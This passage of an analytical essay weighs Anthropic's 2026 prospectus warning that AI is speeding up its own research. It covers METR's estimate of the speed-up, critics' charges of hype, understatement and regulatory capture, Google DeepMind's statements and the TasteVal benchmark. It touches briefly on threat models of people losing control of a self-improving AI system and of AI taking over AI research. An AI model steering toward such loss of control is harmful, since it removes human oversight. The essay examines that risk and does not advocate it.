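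6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

AI can speed up its own development only if nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, holds the research back. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, criticized the June essay in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He said that more AI-written code showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap", and that he did not believe Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down. His point about code was fair, but METR has since provided much better evidence by measuring what the models can do.

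A stronger reply to Cotra is that the people closest to the data were less sure. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling the policy requires. METR said it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed that threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. With figures this close to the threshold, honest people could easily disagree by several months about when Anthropic crossed it.

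### Advertising, or a bid for favorable rules

On 29 September, five weeks before the amendment, the French site Clubic covered the draft prospectus in an article titled *Drôle de pub ! Anthropic alerte contre les "risques existentiels pour l'humanité"* ("Funny kind of ad! Anthropic warns of 'existential risks for humanity'"). Rahmoune (2026) treats the risk factors as publicity. According to the article's summary, Anthropic was devoting a good part of its marketing to the idea that its technology could end the world. In November, a different Clubic writer covered the amendment as a troubling warning.

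Some researchers had made a similar complaint about the June essay. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all boarding the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic had published the essay days after confidentially filing for its share sale. The company did not answer the magazine's questions about the charge that it overstates what its systems can do.

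The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. It fits the amendment better than the passages about existential risk. Investors gain nothing from human extinction, but they may gain a great deal from owning a company whose AI doubles the speed of its research. Anthropic says in the same prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it closes the research loop, so shareholders could take the sentence of 2 November as good news.

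Still, Anthropic's disclosures were an odd way to advertise its acceleration. It put the news among the risk factors, where a false statement could bring a lawsuit, and added that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterward. When it decided on 10 November that it met the threshold, it said so in another amendment. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

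Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence of acceleration is stronger than the published evidence. If he is right, Anthropic withheld the material that would have advertised it best. The redactions count against the idea that publicity was the warning's main purpose, but they do not prove that Anthropic was sincere, because it also had a commercial reason to make them.

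The separate charge that Anthropic was seeking favorable rules came after the amendment. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's November plan for AI legislation "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gets the government to regulate it in ways that suit the industry. Large companies can afford auditors, tests and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, so rules requiring them might protect Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere.

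Part of the plan would set Anthropic back more than most developers, though. Amodei wants developers to wait before they use a new frontier model for AI research, and the company with the best model gives up the most by waiting. That company might still accept the delay if the same rule kept its competitors behind it. Whether the law would favor Anthropic depends on details that Congress has not written, such as which companies count as frontier developers and who pays for the tests.

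### Too little alarm

Mowshowitz complains that, on the contrary, the prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot", along with how much Anthropic would pay for safety. He published his reading of the October filing on 28 October, five days before the amendment. The first of his ten main points is that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

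His third point makes this more serious, because Anthropic is vague about who fears existential risk but direct about its intention to close the research loop, which Mowshowitz calls its core business plan. An investor who judged by emphasis would conclude that recursive self-improvement is mainly an opportunity. Mowshowitz also finds little reassurance in the independent trust that chooses a majority of the board, and describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

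Anthropic could reply that lawyers write risk factors in a flat style whatever the subject, and that it has described the dangers vividly elsewhere, in the June essay and in Amodei's. But investors cannot sue over an essay, and if the company believes what Amodei writes, it had good reason to be just as clear in the prospectus.

The amendment answered part of the complaint. The word "imminently" hardly plays anything down, and the admission about missing an earlier acceleration made the October version more candid about the pace of Anthropic's research. However, none of the reported changes strengthened the passages about existential risk.

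Mowshowitz was blunter after reading METR's study. He wrote on 9 November that acceleration was running several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research. He thinks full recursive self-improvement on such a schedule would probably go very badly. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the unredacted study. This is a sensible remedy if a company is understating a danger, because it doesn't depend on the company's choice of words.

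### A company that condemns itself

Matthew d'Ancona's attack appeared on 25 November, more than three weeks after the amendment and six days after the shares began trading. He first sets out the case for Anthropic. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful purposes" because it objected to fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. It held back a model that was too good at finding security flaws. Its founders and staff have pledged much of their stock to charity. He values these pledges and the company's own contributions at a total of $390 billion, based on the $111.50 price at which the shares first traded.

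He then asks whether the good guys have finally been rewarded, and answers "No. Absolutely not." He calls the company's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality". In this view, the warnings make Anthropic's conduct worse, because people who believe they may be endangering everyone have less excuse for continuing than people who see no danger.

Semafor had made the same accusation as a joke in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and said the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". In one of Semafor's mock risk factors, management considers the collapse of civilization "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission".

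Amodei answered this kind of criticism on 30 November, without naming d'Ancona. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Because several developers can build powerful AI, he thinks that how they build it matters a great deal, as well as whether they should.

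That is a good answer to anyone who thinks all AI development is equally dangerous. But it justifies Anthropic's own AI development only if the company's caution does more good than its speed does harm. If Anthropic's example and safety research cut the risk from every developer by a fifth, but the competition it creates raised that risk by a quarter, the two effects would cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Nobody has measured either effect. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace makes it harder to dismiss the harm from speed or to answer d'Ancona's accusation.

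| Commentator | Date in 2026 | Before or after the amendment | Responding to | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein | June | Before | The June essay | Right to warn, but too mild |
| Rahmoune | 29 September | Before | The draft prospectus | Marketing |
| Mowshowitz | 28 October | Before | The October filing | Plays down the danger |
| Cotra | 6 November | After | The amendment and METR's study | Threshold apparently already crossed |
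| d’Ancona | 25 November | After | The share sale and Anthropic's record | Wrong to continue |
| Sacks | After Amodei's essay of 30 November | After | Amodei's proposed laws | Regulatory capture |

### Motive and truth

Much of this dispute is about Anthropic's motives for issuing its warnings, but those motives do not settle whether the warnings are true. A company can gain from a warning that is correct. In 1986 DuPont, then the world's largest maker of CFCs, announced its support for international limits on these refrigerant chemicals. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and DuPont was also well placed to sell the substitutes.

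A company's motive affects how much its warning should change anyone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's research is accelerating dramatically. If the company would issue its warning 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate to 75% (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.3). If the company would issue it 90% of the time either way, because it helps to sell shares, the estimate should stay at 50%.

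The percentages are invented, but they show the limit of what cynicism can justify. A reader who is certain that Anthropic is advertising should ignore the warning and look for other evidence, but has no reason to conclude that the warning is false. The risk of a lawsuit also discourages false statements, which gives a warning in a prospectus somewhat more weight than the same words in an essay.

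Anthropic's motives matter most where nobody else can check its claims. Its determination of 10 November rests on forecasts it has not published, so readers have to decide how far to trust the company. Its claims about the speed of its research over the past year require less trust, because METR examined the data.

### What METR measured

METR's assessment is the best public evidence on Anthropic's acceleration, though only part of it is public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers worked on the assessment, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

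The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to these tests than its competitors' models are.

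METR saw far more than the public can, though Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Someone looking only at released models might not see a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that the public data fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change in pace. Scores from newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also published a separate assessment of public models on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

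METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. The cause affects whether Anthropic had met its threshold on past progress alone, because one of the policy's two baselines is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors account for 0.18. Without AI, the pace would therefore have been about 1.18, and AI has made progress

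1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

That is well short of double. But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near three times the old pace, and the same calculation then gives 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1. The calculation is crude because it assumes that the different causes add up. Still, it suggests that Cotra's conclusion was possible but not established, and it helps explain why Anthropic relied on its expectations.

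METR's researchers do not seem to have found what they hoped or expected. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters who expected a smaller speed-up can still be wrong, but it is hard to accuse them of hype.

### Google DeepMind and TasteVal

If AI were speeding up research everywhere, other leading companies should notice it too. Google DeepMind at first reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the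 company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organization.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, sounded different in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps to build its successors, a looser use of the term than Anthropic's.

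The two statements can both be true. Suppose each new gain takes 30% more research effort than the last, and AI supplies the extra 30%. AI would then be a major factor in the gains, and the index would still rise at its old rate. The October figures describe research that Google had done some months earlier, so the company's pace may have changed since. However, Google chose the index and what to publish about it, and an executive in an interview has as much reason to sound impressive as Anthropic does. Google's October report is still a useful counterexample, because it shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without developing AI any faster.

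*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) addresses a narrower question, whether AI can choose good experiments. Anthropic had conceded in June that its models were weakest at this kind of judgment. The test gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that coding skill would not be mistaken for good judgment.

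Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task, a harder standard than a typical expert's attempt. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, needing about 43% as much computing power for the same result. Computing power is one of the scarcest resources at an AI company, so choosing experiments well could speed up research even if nobody wrote code any faster.

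The efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best human attempts three or four months before Opus 5.5. But the trend covers only ten months, or about three doublings, which is a short record to project into 2027.

Eight tasks are also a small sample of what researchers do. In TasteVal, somebody had already decided which problems were worth solving and how to score the answers. A research director has to choose among problems without knowing whether any can be solved, and may not learn for a year whether the choice was right. TasteVal makes it harder to argue that AI has no research judgment, but it does not measure how much AI speeds up a whole company's work.

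### Faster research and slower institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that even if Anthropic's research has doubled in speed, the rest of the world may not change twice as fast. They published it on 10 November, the same day as Anthropic's second amendment. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations, more than the models' abilities, will determine how soon its effects arrive.

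In medicine, for example, a model might find a promising drug in an afternoon, but the drug would still need years of trials, and doctors would still have to learn to prescribe it. Doubling the speed of AI research would make little difference to a hospital that has not yet adopted last year's models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate and TasteVal both depend on tasks that somebody can score, so the evidence for acceleration comes mostly from the kind of task AI does best.

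Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument about slow adoption is weaker inside an AI company. Anthropic needs no clinical trial to use a new model in its own research, and its staff adopt new tools faster than almost anyone. If people lose control of an AI system during its development, it will not matter that hospitals and courts were slow to use it. The argument is somewhat reassuring about jobs and the economy, but much less so about the danger that Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect. The three researchers do not recommend waiting. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against the risks of AI.

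### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic was still assessing its data when it announced on 10 November that it met the threshold. Zinner reports that in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had written that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration". Searches up to early December found no later filing that withdrew the determination and no statement from Anthropic answering the press coverage of the amendment. American securities law restricts what a company may say publicly while it is selling shares, so Anthropic's silence in November does not reveal much.

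Anthropic's actions at the end of the month are more informative. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic was giving up sales that its new shareholders might have expected, which is hard to explain as advertising. But the pause covers public releases, while the acceleration Anthropic warned about comes from the models its own researchers use.

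Anthropic's current policy is still the version that took effect on 8 July, four months before the company concluded that it had met the threshold. The company last updated its policy page on 2 December.
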